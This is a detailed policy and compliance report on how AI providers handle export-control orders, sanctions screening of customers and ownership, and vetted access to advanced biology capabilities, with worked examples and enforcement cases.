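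The government's case is strongest for controlling the weights, because anyone who obtains them can run the model. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that these include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

On these arguments, the critics have the better case about ordinary chat, especially for foreign persons inside the United States. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, former Commerce adviser Alasdair Phillips-Robins thought the letter was so badly drafted that it "might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", but Anthropic could hardly have relied on that reading on a Friday evening, under threat of criminal penalties.

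Commerce might have had other options, though none looks easy. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some models on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia. However, the statute that grants them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and gives the Treasury no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

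#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Critics of the June order argue that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power whose existence is in doubt. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the bill as clarifying BIS's authority over cloud services and says it could also affect how BIS interprets its powers over AI models.

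The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they could not legally import. The Senate version covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). A law with that scope would not have supported an order against Canadians or the British government. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote on July 30, 2026, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. If it passed, BIS would have to write rules specifying which items and countries it covered.

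BIS has meanwhile restricted some remote access without the bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS does not have to treat each remote session as an export. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, not on the individual user's nationality.

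#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The one known lawsuit over the order ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers using Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

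Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce could therefore try the same legal theory again. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for releasing new models, S&P Global reported.

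### Obeying such an order without a full shutdown

The legal question is unresolved, and each reading of the law would require engineers to build a different access control. Some of these controls are far easier to build than others.

| What the law controls | Who needs a licence | What the provider must build |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign persons who can obtain a copy, mostly staff | Internal access controls; customers are unaffected |
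| Certain dangerous replies | Foreign persons who ask for them | Proof of status for those requests only |
| Any use from outside the United States | People abroad, perhaps including Americans | A location check |
| Any use by a foreign person | Foreign persons everywhere | Proof of status for every user |

Anthropic interpreted its order in the broadest way, shown in the last row. A provider in that position has to block access to the restricted model by default, instead of allowing it, and restore access to people as they prove they are eligible. In the meantime, it can direct everyone else to an older model, since the June order did not restrict Anthropic's other models.

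#### Individual users

An order against all foreign persons is in one respect simpler than the ordinary deemed-export rule, because the provider needs to know only whether a user is a foreign person, not which country a foreign user comes from. A US passport or permanent resident card, with a selfie, would be enough for most people. Citizens without a passport could use a birth or naturalisation certificate with photo ID, and refugees would need a separate process. The provider could then delete the documents and keep only the result, the type of evidence and the date.

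Anthropic's current identity check accepts driving licences, which do not prove status, so the company would need a separate process. It would also have to stop verified users from sharing their accounts. The physical security keys in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are a good model for this.

Americans abroad are not foreign persons, but the June letter also covered ordinary exports. Sending a controlled item out of the country can be an export even if an American receives it, so a US citizen in Paris might need a licence if use counts as an export at all. Until Commerce clarified this, a cautious provider would require both proof of status and a US location.

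A provider could not verify all its users' status in an evening. At 500,000 people a day, a generous figure for a process that involves documents, it would have verified 9 million by the time the June order ended 18 days later. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions. A provider could prepare by letting users prove their status in advance, but few would hand over a passport because of an order that may never come. It seems more realistic to have the process ready and offer it first to those who most need the restricted model.

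#### Multinational customers

A provider cannot check every employee of a large customer, and usually doesn't need to, because the customer can do it. The customer can work out who is eligible, put those people in a separate workspace with access to the restricted model, and certify to the provider that it has done so. The provider should keep the certificate, restrict the model to that workspace, and be able to switch off one customer's access without affecting others. Greenberg Traurig advises both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

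The customer's own records may not be enough. Passing a US employer's right-to-work check does not establish an employee's nationality, because people on temporary work visas pass too. An office in Germany has probably never asked whether an employee also holds a US passport. Asking staff about citizenship also creates legal risks, because US law limits how employers may treat workers differently on that basis. The company should keep the answers away from managers who decide on hiring and promotion.

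Replies can also reach people who have no access to the model. An American employee might use the model to write code and save it where a colleague in Bangalore can read it. The colleague needs no licence if the law controls only use of the model, but sharing the code could itself be an export if the law controls certain replies as technology. Until the customer knows which reading applies, it should keep work on sensitive subjects such as software vulnerabilities in folders that only eligible staff can open.

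#### Products built on the model

A company like Legion uses a provider's model in software it sells to lawyers. It could keep its US developers on the restricted model and move its Canadian developers to an older one, but it would also have to consider whether its customers may use the restricted model. A business that knows all its users can ask them for proof of eligibility or rely on their employers to check. A public app with anonymous users can do neither, so it would have to stop using the restricted model.

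Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms, so people blocked from Anthropic's own website could still use Claude there. Each platform would have to apply the same rule to its own customers, and Anthropic would need contracts that let it demand this at short notice.

#### The provider's own employees

A provider's foreign staff may include some who can copy the weights, some who test the model and some who only use it to write emails. They pose very different risks, but the June order covered them all. A provider should know in advance which employees can reach the weights, and have a licence application ready for essential foreign researchers. It also needs enough eligible engineers to keep its safety systems running while it waits for a licensing decision.

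#### Approving organisations instead of nationalities

The June 26 letter was much easier to follow than the first one. Lutnick approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to find out those employees' nationalities. It only had to know whether a user worked for one of the organisations, which the employer can confirm and keep up to date through its work accounts.

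This approach has gaps too. The exemption covered "foreign national employees", which may leave out contractors. A German subsidiary of an American company on the list is a separate legal entity and itself a foreign person, so it may need to be listed separately. Because Lutnick could change the list at any time, Anthropic had to be ready to remove an organisation as quickly as it had added one.

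A government that wants to avoid another worldwide shutdown could start with a list like this, or give the provider a few days to build access controls before the order takes effect. If it does neither, the provider should ask Commerce at once whether the order covers use of the model or only the weights, whether it applies to Americans abroad, and whether a customer's written certification is enough. If certification is enough, the provider could restore access for many business customers within days, without asking their employees for passports.

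## Screening for sanctioned persons and hidden owners

The government chose the organisations that Lutnick approved by name in June, but a provider that accepts ordinary business customers has to find out for itself whether a customer is under sanctions or owned by someone who is.

Export controls cover particular items, so a company barred from receiving an advanced chip may still be able to buy office software. Full US sanctions bar almost any dealing with the people they name. Some also cover nearly everyone in a territory, such as Iran, North Korea or Crimea, even if they are on no list. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these rules, which cover services as well as goods. According to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), one person agreed in September 2026 to pay $1,427,230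 in a case that included management advice to an Iranian software company.

A US company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know whom it was serving. The consultancy K2 Integrity explains that OFAC does not need to show knowledge or intent, although both count against a company when OFAC sets the penalty. Many export violations also carry civil liability without knowledge, but some export rules, including the November rule on chips in data centres, apply only to a seller with "knowledge" of a certain fact.

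### The main lists

OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List) has the most severe effect. US companies must stop dealing with anyone on the list and freeze any of that person's property they hold. For an AI company, this could include prepaid credit, which it would have to hold and report to OFAC within ten business days. Refunding the money would be a violation.

The Commerce Department requires a licence to send items covered by the export rules to organisations on its Entity List. Its opinions on cloud software suggest that using a model remotely is not an export. If so, a company that is only on the Entity List could lawfully use a chat assistant, while a company on the SDN List could not. If the government's theory behind the June order is right, the company on the Entity List might need a licence to use one.

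The EU and the UK keep their own lists, which bind companies operating there, including the European subsidiaries of American providers. These lists partly overlap with OFAC's. A provider with customers in all these places normally screens everyone against every list, because running separate checks for each office would make mistakes more likely.

### Matching a name

To screen a person, the provider needs a name, a birth date and a country. For a business, it needs the registered name, the address and the names of the owners and directors. Software compares these details with sanctions lists and flags possible matches. A reviewer clears each one or escalates it to someone who can block the account.

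The software has to look for similar names as well as identical ones, because an Arabic, Persian or Russian name can be spelled many ways in the Latin alphabet. One Iraqi man whom OFAC listed in September appears as both Khaldoon Naser Maryoosh Al Abada and Khaldun Nasir Mariyush Al-'Ibada. A common technique counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one spelling into another. "Khaldoon" becomes "Khaldun" in two changes, but "Ali" becomes "Adi", a different name, in only one. Many systems therefore also compare how names sound, as OFAC's search tool does. Looser matching finds more disguised spellings but also flags more innocent people.

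Suppose a dentist in Toronto named Mohammad Hosein Abassi buys a subscription. The screening software flags his name because OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) added a Mohammad Hossein Abbasi to the SDN List on November 23. A reviewer can clear the dentist by his birth date, since he was born in May 1991 and OFAC gives the listed man's birth date as August 23, 1977. The different spelling would not be enough to clear him, nor would his Canadian address or passport, because people on the list can move or hold a second nationality. If the birth dates had matched, the reviewer could have compared the listed man's birthplace, Tehran, with the one on the dentist's passport, which might be Shiraz.

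Checking birth dates can greatly reduce false name matches. Suppose loose name matching flags 5,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 customers, nearly all of them wrongly, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. That period contains about 18,262 dates, so if the provider also requires an exact birth date match, fewer than one innocent customer should remain flagged on average. If it accepts any birth year within one year of the listed one, about 300 should remain.

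Exact matching is risky, though, because the details on the lists are often uncertain. For another man in the September update, OFAC gives two possible birth years, 1965 and 1978, and both an Iraqi and a Canadian passport. Some of the passports in that update had already expired, so a customer with a different passport number may still be the listed person. A customer can also type a false birth date. A typed date that clearly differs from the listed one is probably enough to clear a hit for a cheap subscription, but the provider should check the date against a document for a large contract or a close match.

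The provider has to repeat the comparison whenever a list changes. It should record why it cleared the dentist, so that the same hit doesn't interrupt the account every time, and reopen the case if OFAC changes the entry. It also needs to update any copied data. In March 2022, Bank of America learned that an outside vendor's directory, which it used to route payments, included banks that OFAC had blocked. This was one of four problems behind an $11,662,930 settlement, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a post on a blog about sanctions enforcement. An AI company could make a similar mistake by continuing to use an old list of approved customers.

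Small companies can also be held liable for dealing with sanctioned parties. Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, had told its staff to compare names, addresses and phone numbers with the SDN List. It still arranged a shipment from a sanctioned supplier in China, and it agreed to pay $175,015 (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026).

OFAC expects a company's controls to fit its risks but does not prescribe a screening method. A signed-out visitor gives no name, so the provider can check only location. For a free account, the provider can screen the name and birth date the user typed, but this will catch only sanctioned people who entered their real details. The provider can reasonably screen businesses with large contracts much more thoroughly, partly because a business can be under sanctions without being on a list.

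### Working out who owns a customer

Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has not named the company.

Suppose a software firm in Dubai applies for API access. Its founders own 50%, a holding company owns 30% and a businessman on the SDN List owns 20%. A bank on the SDN List owns half of the holding company. Neither the software firm nor the holding company is on any sanctions list.

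The bank owns 50% of the holding company, so the holding company is itself blocked and its whole 30% stake in the software firm counts. The businessman's 20% brings the total to 50%, so the software firm is blocked too.

The holding company's full 30% counts because the bank owns half of the holding company. Multiplying the percentages would count only 15%, which with the businessman's 20% makes 35%, and the firm would wrongly appear to be clear. If the bank owned only 49% of the holding company, the holding company would not be blocked and none of its 30% would count. That would leave only the businessman's 20%, and the provider could lawfully serve the firm, though OFAC advises caution when blocked persons own large minority stakes.

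Other countries could treat the same company differently. The UK's ownership threshold is more than 50%, and it does not normally add together the stakes of unconnected owners. But UK and EU sanctions also cover companies that a listed person controls by other means, such as the power to appoint most of the board.

In October 2026, OFAC settled a case with Extreme Networks, an American company that sells AI and cloud networking products. Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026) describes how the company sold equipment and software to MMZA, a Russian missile manufacturer. Almaz Antey, a state arms company, had owned most of MMZA since 2002, and OFAC put Almaz Antey on its SDN List in 2014. Because of that ownership, MMZA was blocked throughout the sales. Searching the list for MMZA would have found nothing, however, because the US government did not list it by name until June 2022, three months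 after the sales ended.

Extreme's Russian subsidiary also hid the customer by naming another company as the end user on all nine orders. The American compliance team reviewed every order but missed the clues. Seven orders listed MMZA email addresses or its Moscow office as the destination. When Extreme asked its distributor for the end user's website, the distributor twice sent MMZA's. According to Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, Extreme agreed to pay $1,529,685 to settle with OFAC, and the penalties totaled more than $2.5 million including the Justice Department's parallel case.

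An AI provider could hold similar clues. If an account is in one company's name but its users sign in with another company's email addresses, the provider should use the data it already has to find out why.

#### The affiliates rule and Anthropic's ownership limit

Commerce adopted a similar test in September 2025. Until then, the Entity List's licence requirement did not cover a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary unless Commerce had listed the subsidiary too. The "affiliates rule" extended the requirement to any foreign company that was at least 50% owned, in total, by businesses on the Entity List or certain other lists. An exporter that knew a company had a listed owner but not how large the owner's stake was had to find out or get a licence.

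The rule applied for about six weeks before Commerce suspended it for a year in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce, so the rule's future may depend on trade negotiations. If the rule returns, a provider that already records who owns its customers could apply it quickly.

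Anthropic also announced its own ownership limit in September 2025. It already refused service in countries such as China, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. It now bars organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, wherever the organisations operate. The ban also covers other ownership structures that give such companies control.

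This is a company policy about where a customer's owners are based, so no government list can show whether a customer breaks it. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group is barred even if neither company is sanctioned. A California start-up whose only owner is a Chinese citizen living there would not be barred under the 50% test, because no company in an unsupported region owns it.

| Test | Owners that count | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
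|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | Blocked persons, added together | 50% or more | Almost no dealings without a licence | In force |
| Commerce's affiliates rule | Companies on the Entity List and certain other lists, added together | 50% or more | Licence needed for covered exports | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| Anthropic's policy | Companies headquartered in unsupported regions | More than 50%, or control | No service from Anthropic | Announced September 2025 |

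The small difference in thresholds matters for a joint venture owned equally by an American and a Chinese company. If the Chinese company is on the SDN List, OFAC's rule blocks the venture. If it is not under sanctions, the venture falls just short of Anthropic's threshold of more than 50%, and the result depends on whether the Chinese company controls the venture.

The ownership percentages are easy to apply once known, but they are hard to get because many countries do not publish company owners and customers can lie about who owns them. A provider can ask each business customer for an ownership chart and check it against company registers or a commercial database. For small accounts, these checks may cost more than the account earns, so many providers will have to rely on a signed declaration and investigate only when something looks wrong.

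### Location data that companies did not use

Several technology companies have paid penalties for serving people in sanctioned territories when their own systems held evidence of where those people were. K2 Integrity says OFAC's settlements with the cryptocurrency companies BitGo and BitPay established that a company may have "reason to know" where a user is if it has the user's IP address.

| Company and year | Settlement | Apparent violations | What went wrong |
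|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo, 2020 | $98,830 | 183 | It recorded IP addresses for login security but did not use them for sanctions |
| BitPay, 2021 | $507,375 | 2,102 | It screened merchants but did not use the location data it held on their buyers |
| Poloniex, 2023 | $7.59 million | 65,942 | It served customers whose details or IP addresses pointed to sanctioned places |
| Exodus, 2025 | $3,103,360 | 254 | Its support staff helped users they knew were in Iran |
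| TradeStation, 2026 | $1,110,661 | 481 | Both of its location blocks failed on its mobile app |

AI companies have arrangements like those in the first two cases. Chat services keep IP addresses to spot suspicious logins, as BitGo did, so they could hardly claim to have no information about users' locations. BitPay's position resembled that of a provider whose model runs inside another company's app. BitPay checked its direct customers but also received data about the people those customers served. An AI provider that receives end users' locations from a developer should screen those as well. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg similarly concludes from the Poloniex settlement that companies should use all the location information available to them.

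Some staff at Exodus, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, knew about the sanctions on Iran and still advised users there to hide their location with a VPN, according to OFAC (2025). Better software would not have solved this problem. DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) recommends that companies build sanctions controls into customer support, as well as the product, from launch.

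TradeStation, an online stockbroker, is the most useful case for engineers because its system was sensible on paper. OFAC (2026) says the company compared its existing customers with the SDN List every day, used a firewall to block IP addresses from sanctioned places, and used a separate tool to check the address again at login.

The second check had not worked on the mobile app since 2018. New software sent mobile traffic through a server in the United States, and the tool checked the server's address instead of the user's. In June 2021, an employee turned off the firewall's location block to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. For almost a year, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade through the app.

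TradeStation had tools that should have revealed the fault. One simulated visits from sanctioned countries, but the company's internet providers blocked these tests before they reached its systems. Another service sent compliance staff a daily report of blocked attempts, but an employee let the subscription lapse in September 2021, and nobody acted on the missing reports for more than eight months.

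TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from the 481 trades, so the penalty was over 550 times its revenue from them. OFAC started from only half the value of the trades because the company had reported them itself and the case was not egregious. It then halved that figure again after weighing other factors.

When a developer's server passes on requests from an app, an AI provider can mistake the server's location for the user's. The provider sees the server's address, perhaps in Virginia, while the user may be in Tehran. It can require the developer to block sanctioned locations or to send the user's country with each request. It should also test its block from outside after every update, and treat a sudden fall to zero blocked attempts as a fault until someone explains it.

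### Ordinary people in sanctioned countries

The main US sanctions statute exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value and "informational materials" such as books, films and news. An American publisher can therefore sell an existing novel to a reader in Iran.

It is less clear whether these exemptions cover a chat assistant. OFAC's Iran regulations exclude from the exemption any material that does not fully exist when the transaction takes place. A model writes its answer after the user asks, so the answer looks more like made-to-order work than a finished book. A provider could argue that a general explanation of photosynthesis is information in any ordinary sense, but it would take a considerable risk by relying on that argument without OFAC's agreement.

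OFAC can also permit a whole category of activity through a general licence, which nobody has to apply for. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, it issued General License D-2, which covered many online communication services, including social media, video calls and automated translation. The licence was issued two months before ChatGPT came out and did not mention AI assistants. An assistant that mainly translates messages would have a fairly good claim to be covered, but a coding assistant would have a much weaker one. A provider would also need to confirm that the licence was still in force and had not changed.

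A company can apply for its own specific licence. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran in 2019 and restored full service there in January 2021 after OFAC gave it a licence. Such a licence would be harder to get now because, since September 10, 2026, OFAC's default has been to deny Iran-related applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in certain circumstances, such as a risk to life.

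Providers therefore have good reason to block more than the law requires. A penalty can be thousands of times what a provider earns from an account, while refusing a free user loses it little. Most of the harm falls on the user. A student in Tehran may lose a tutor or a translator despite not being on any sanctions list or having any link to the government. Many such users will turn to a VPN, which makes honest people look like evaders and makes the provider's location data less reliable.

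Careless blocking also affects people who live outside sanctioned countries. In December 2018, the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people who had only visited a sanctioned country. It later apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. A provider can avoid this by blocking the session instead of the account, so that a Canadian visiting family in Iran regains access after leaving. Blocking sessions may not be enough after months of logins from Iran, which suggest that the user lives there.

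### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the US government proposed making cloud companies collect much of the information that sanctions screening needs. The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal partly on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity. American firms that rent out computing power would have had to verify foreign customers' identities through a written "customer identification program". According to the National Law Review, the duty would have extended to foreign resellers, and companies would have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) adds that providers would have had to certify their programmes every year.

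The proposal covered infrastructure on which customers run their own software, so it would probably not have applied to an ordinary chat assistant. It defined a beneficial owner as anyone who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25% of it. A provider that asked only about such people could have missed the businessman who owned 20% of the Dubai firm, even though his stake was enough for the firm to be blocked.

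The industry group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition of covered services was incoherent and that the proposal did not explain what would make a programme sufficient. It also said the government had ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers, a serious problem when another business resells the service.

Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposal's AI reporting provisions, but the 2021 order remained.

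The November 2026 chip rule requires some of the same investigation, but of far fewer customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres must examine their customers' direct and indirect ownership for links to China and the other countries it covers. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for needing a licence at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by dividing a customer's work among data centres that function as one system. Those that already supplied more than this amount to companies with such links have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

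## Deciding who may use advanced biology capabilities

Full US sanctions bar a customer from nearly everything a provider offers. Limits on biology are narrower. Almost anyone may use the model, but only some people may use it for certain kinds of laboratory science. AI companies set these limits mainly by estimating how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which depends on what that person can already do.

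### Thresholds that describe a user

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do something harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI each set two uplift thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds describe a kind of user as well as a kind of weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, a model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced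 team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 in May to better match the threat the company has in mind.

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defines them in similar terms, with one addition to the Critical level.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make and use a known type of weapon |
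| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks some rare expertise | Develop and use a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a human |

A state weapons programme is the obvious example of a well-resourced team. In explaining Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active offensive programmes.

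Both companies already treat their strongest models as past the lower threshold. OpenAI first did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 still falls short of the higher threshold, CB-2. It based this judgment on expert attempts to misuse the model, automated tests and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists.

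The same answer can give one person a lot of uplift and another none. For a request *r* and a user with attribute *a*, such as their training, uplift can be written as

*u*(*r*, *a*) = P(success | *a*, with the model's answer to *r*) − P(success | *a*, without it).

Suppose a chemistry student and an experienced virologist both get the same two answers. The invented percentages below show each person's chance of completing the work before and after reading each answer.

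| The model's answer | Student | Virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions for a well-known technique | 1% → 10% | 95% → 95% |
| An unfamiliar design for a new protein | 0% → 0% | 5% → 30% |

The instructions help only the student, since the virologist has used the technique for years. But the student could not make or test the protein, so the design is useful only to the virologist.

This complicates the case for checking people's professions. Admitting only trained biologists deals fairly well with the CB-1 risk, because they gain little from help with known techniques. It does much less about the CB-2 risk, because trained biologists are best able to use the most advanced help. A professional check is therefore easier to defend while a model is below CB-2. If a later model crosses that threshold, the provider will need to know much more about what a scientist is working on and for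 whom.

### What trials with novices have found

Researchers measure uplift by giving novices the same task and letting some use a model while others use only the internet. The results so far depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Neither model had its usual safeguards. These averages are rough because there were so few participants, and a plan that scores well could still fail in practice.

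Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations published a broader trial in early 2026. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to leading models of the time were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison, novices with a model beat experts without one. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so some participants probably did not use them as effectively as they could have.

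In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 77 novices to work with leading AI models of the time and 76 to work with only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four people with a model completed the core of that process, compared with five without one.

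The people with a model did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. So few people in either group finished the whole process that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate.

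The models of 2025 therefore gave novices a lot of help with knowledge and planning, but much less with hands-on work. Current models are considerably stronger, and Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Novices' lack of practical skill may also matter less in future, because Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly.

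A provider setting limits today can't determine its newest model's uplift from these trials, so it has to rely largely on its own tests and on how bad the worst outcome could be. The severity of that outcome can justify blocking many harmless requests if the people who need the capability can get it another way.

### Fable 5's default for people nobody has vetted

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. It rerouted blocked questions to Opus 4.8 at launch, according to HLTH (2026), and to Opus 5 by August. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers, who objected that the company was advertising a tool for drug discovery while rerouting questions about biology and chemistry.

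Anthropic had expected many false rejections, but says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the safeguards. Programmers and lawyers could use the model while biologists had to wait.

The safeguard depends on a classifier that Anthropic trains from written rules for what to block and allow. For the August update, the company rewrote the rules to spell out more harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic deliberately keeps this safety margin because a classifier set to block only dangerous content would let some of it through whenever it made a small mistake.

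The resulting cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks does not measure how much the update helped biologists. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, including 870 everyday health and school questions and 130 professional research requests. A new classifier that allowed 850 of the everyday questions and none of the research would still achieve an 85% cut. Anthropic's own account suggests something similar happened, since professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

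The figure also does not measure how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no rate.

Some valuable medical research falls in the blocked area. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist who asked Fable 5 for similar help today would be asking about a toxin, so an Opus model would answer instead.

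The fallback model may not stay clearly weaker at the dangerous task for long. Anthropic publishes scores for designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target. Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, scores 79.1%, while Opus 5.5, from the class of models that Fable falls back to, scores 82.6% with its safeguards off. A provider whose fallback model catches up must either keep an old model running for blocked requests or limit the newer fallback model too. Anthropic seems to have limited its newer fallback models at least to some extent, because its access programme for biologists loosens safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

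### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic has exempted some users from its biology classifiers since at least May 2025. At that time, it vetted them by hand, checking whether each organisation was legitimate, whether it followed company policy and how well it protected information.

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, is a larger version of this exemption. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Only a set of US organisations could use that model at the time, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Life-science researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 as well.

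Members get safeguards designed for professional research and development. Every other safeguard stays in place, so an approved virologist does not also get help with writing exploits. Separate approvals limit the damage if Anthropic misjudges an applicant or someone steals an account.

Members also have to accept more monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. A drug company with unpublished molecules may find this harder to accept than an identity check. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the automated checks on data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until it is available, Anthropic lets eligible cybersecurity customers keep an existing no-retention agreement for Mythos 5.2, but it mentions no such exception for life scientists.

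The programme is designed for organisations. In its September announcement, Anthropic referred to vetted "individuals and organizations", but its page on Mythos 5.2 describes access only for vetted organisations, so a scientist who works alone has no obvious way to get access.

### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI has several programmes, which differ in how powerful a model they offer and how much applicants have to prove. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers with good purposes. It offers less restricted services to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

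#### Trusted Access for Biology Research

This programme lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology, but only for the work described in their approved applications. The permitted categories are broad and include vaccine development, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which would cover an investor examining a biotechnology company.

The application is also a contract. OpenAI asks the organisation to promise that it has:

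- misconduct policies and ways to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate
- a named person who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme

The organisation must report misuse, unauthorised access or any breach of the terms within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless the organisation is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and a false statement in the application counts as a serious breach of contract.

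These promises put pressure on an established university or drug company, which has money and a reputation to lose. A front company set up to get access has neither, so the promises do little to deter it. OpenAI therefore needs evidence about new or obscure applicants from outside the form, such as publications, a laboratory's safety registration or a call to a known official.

#### GPT-Rosalind

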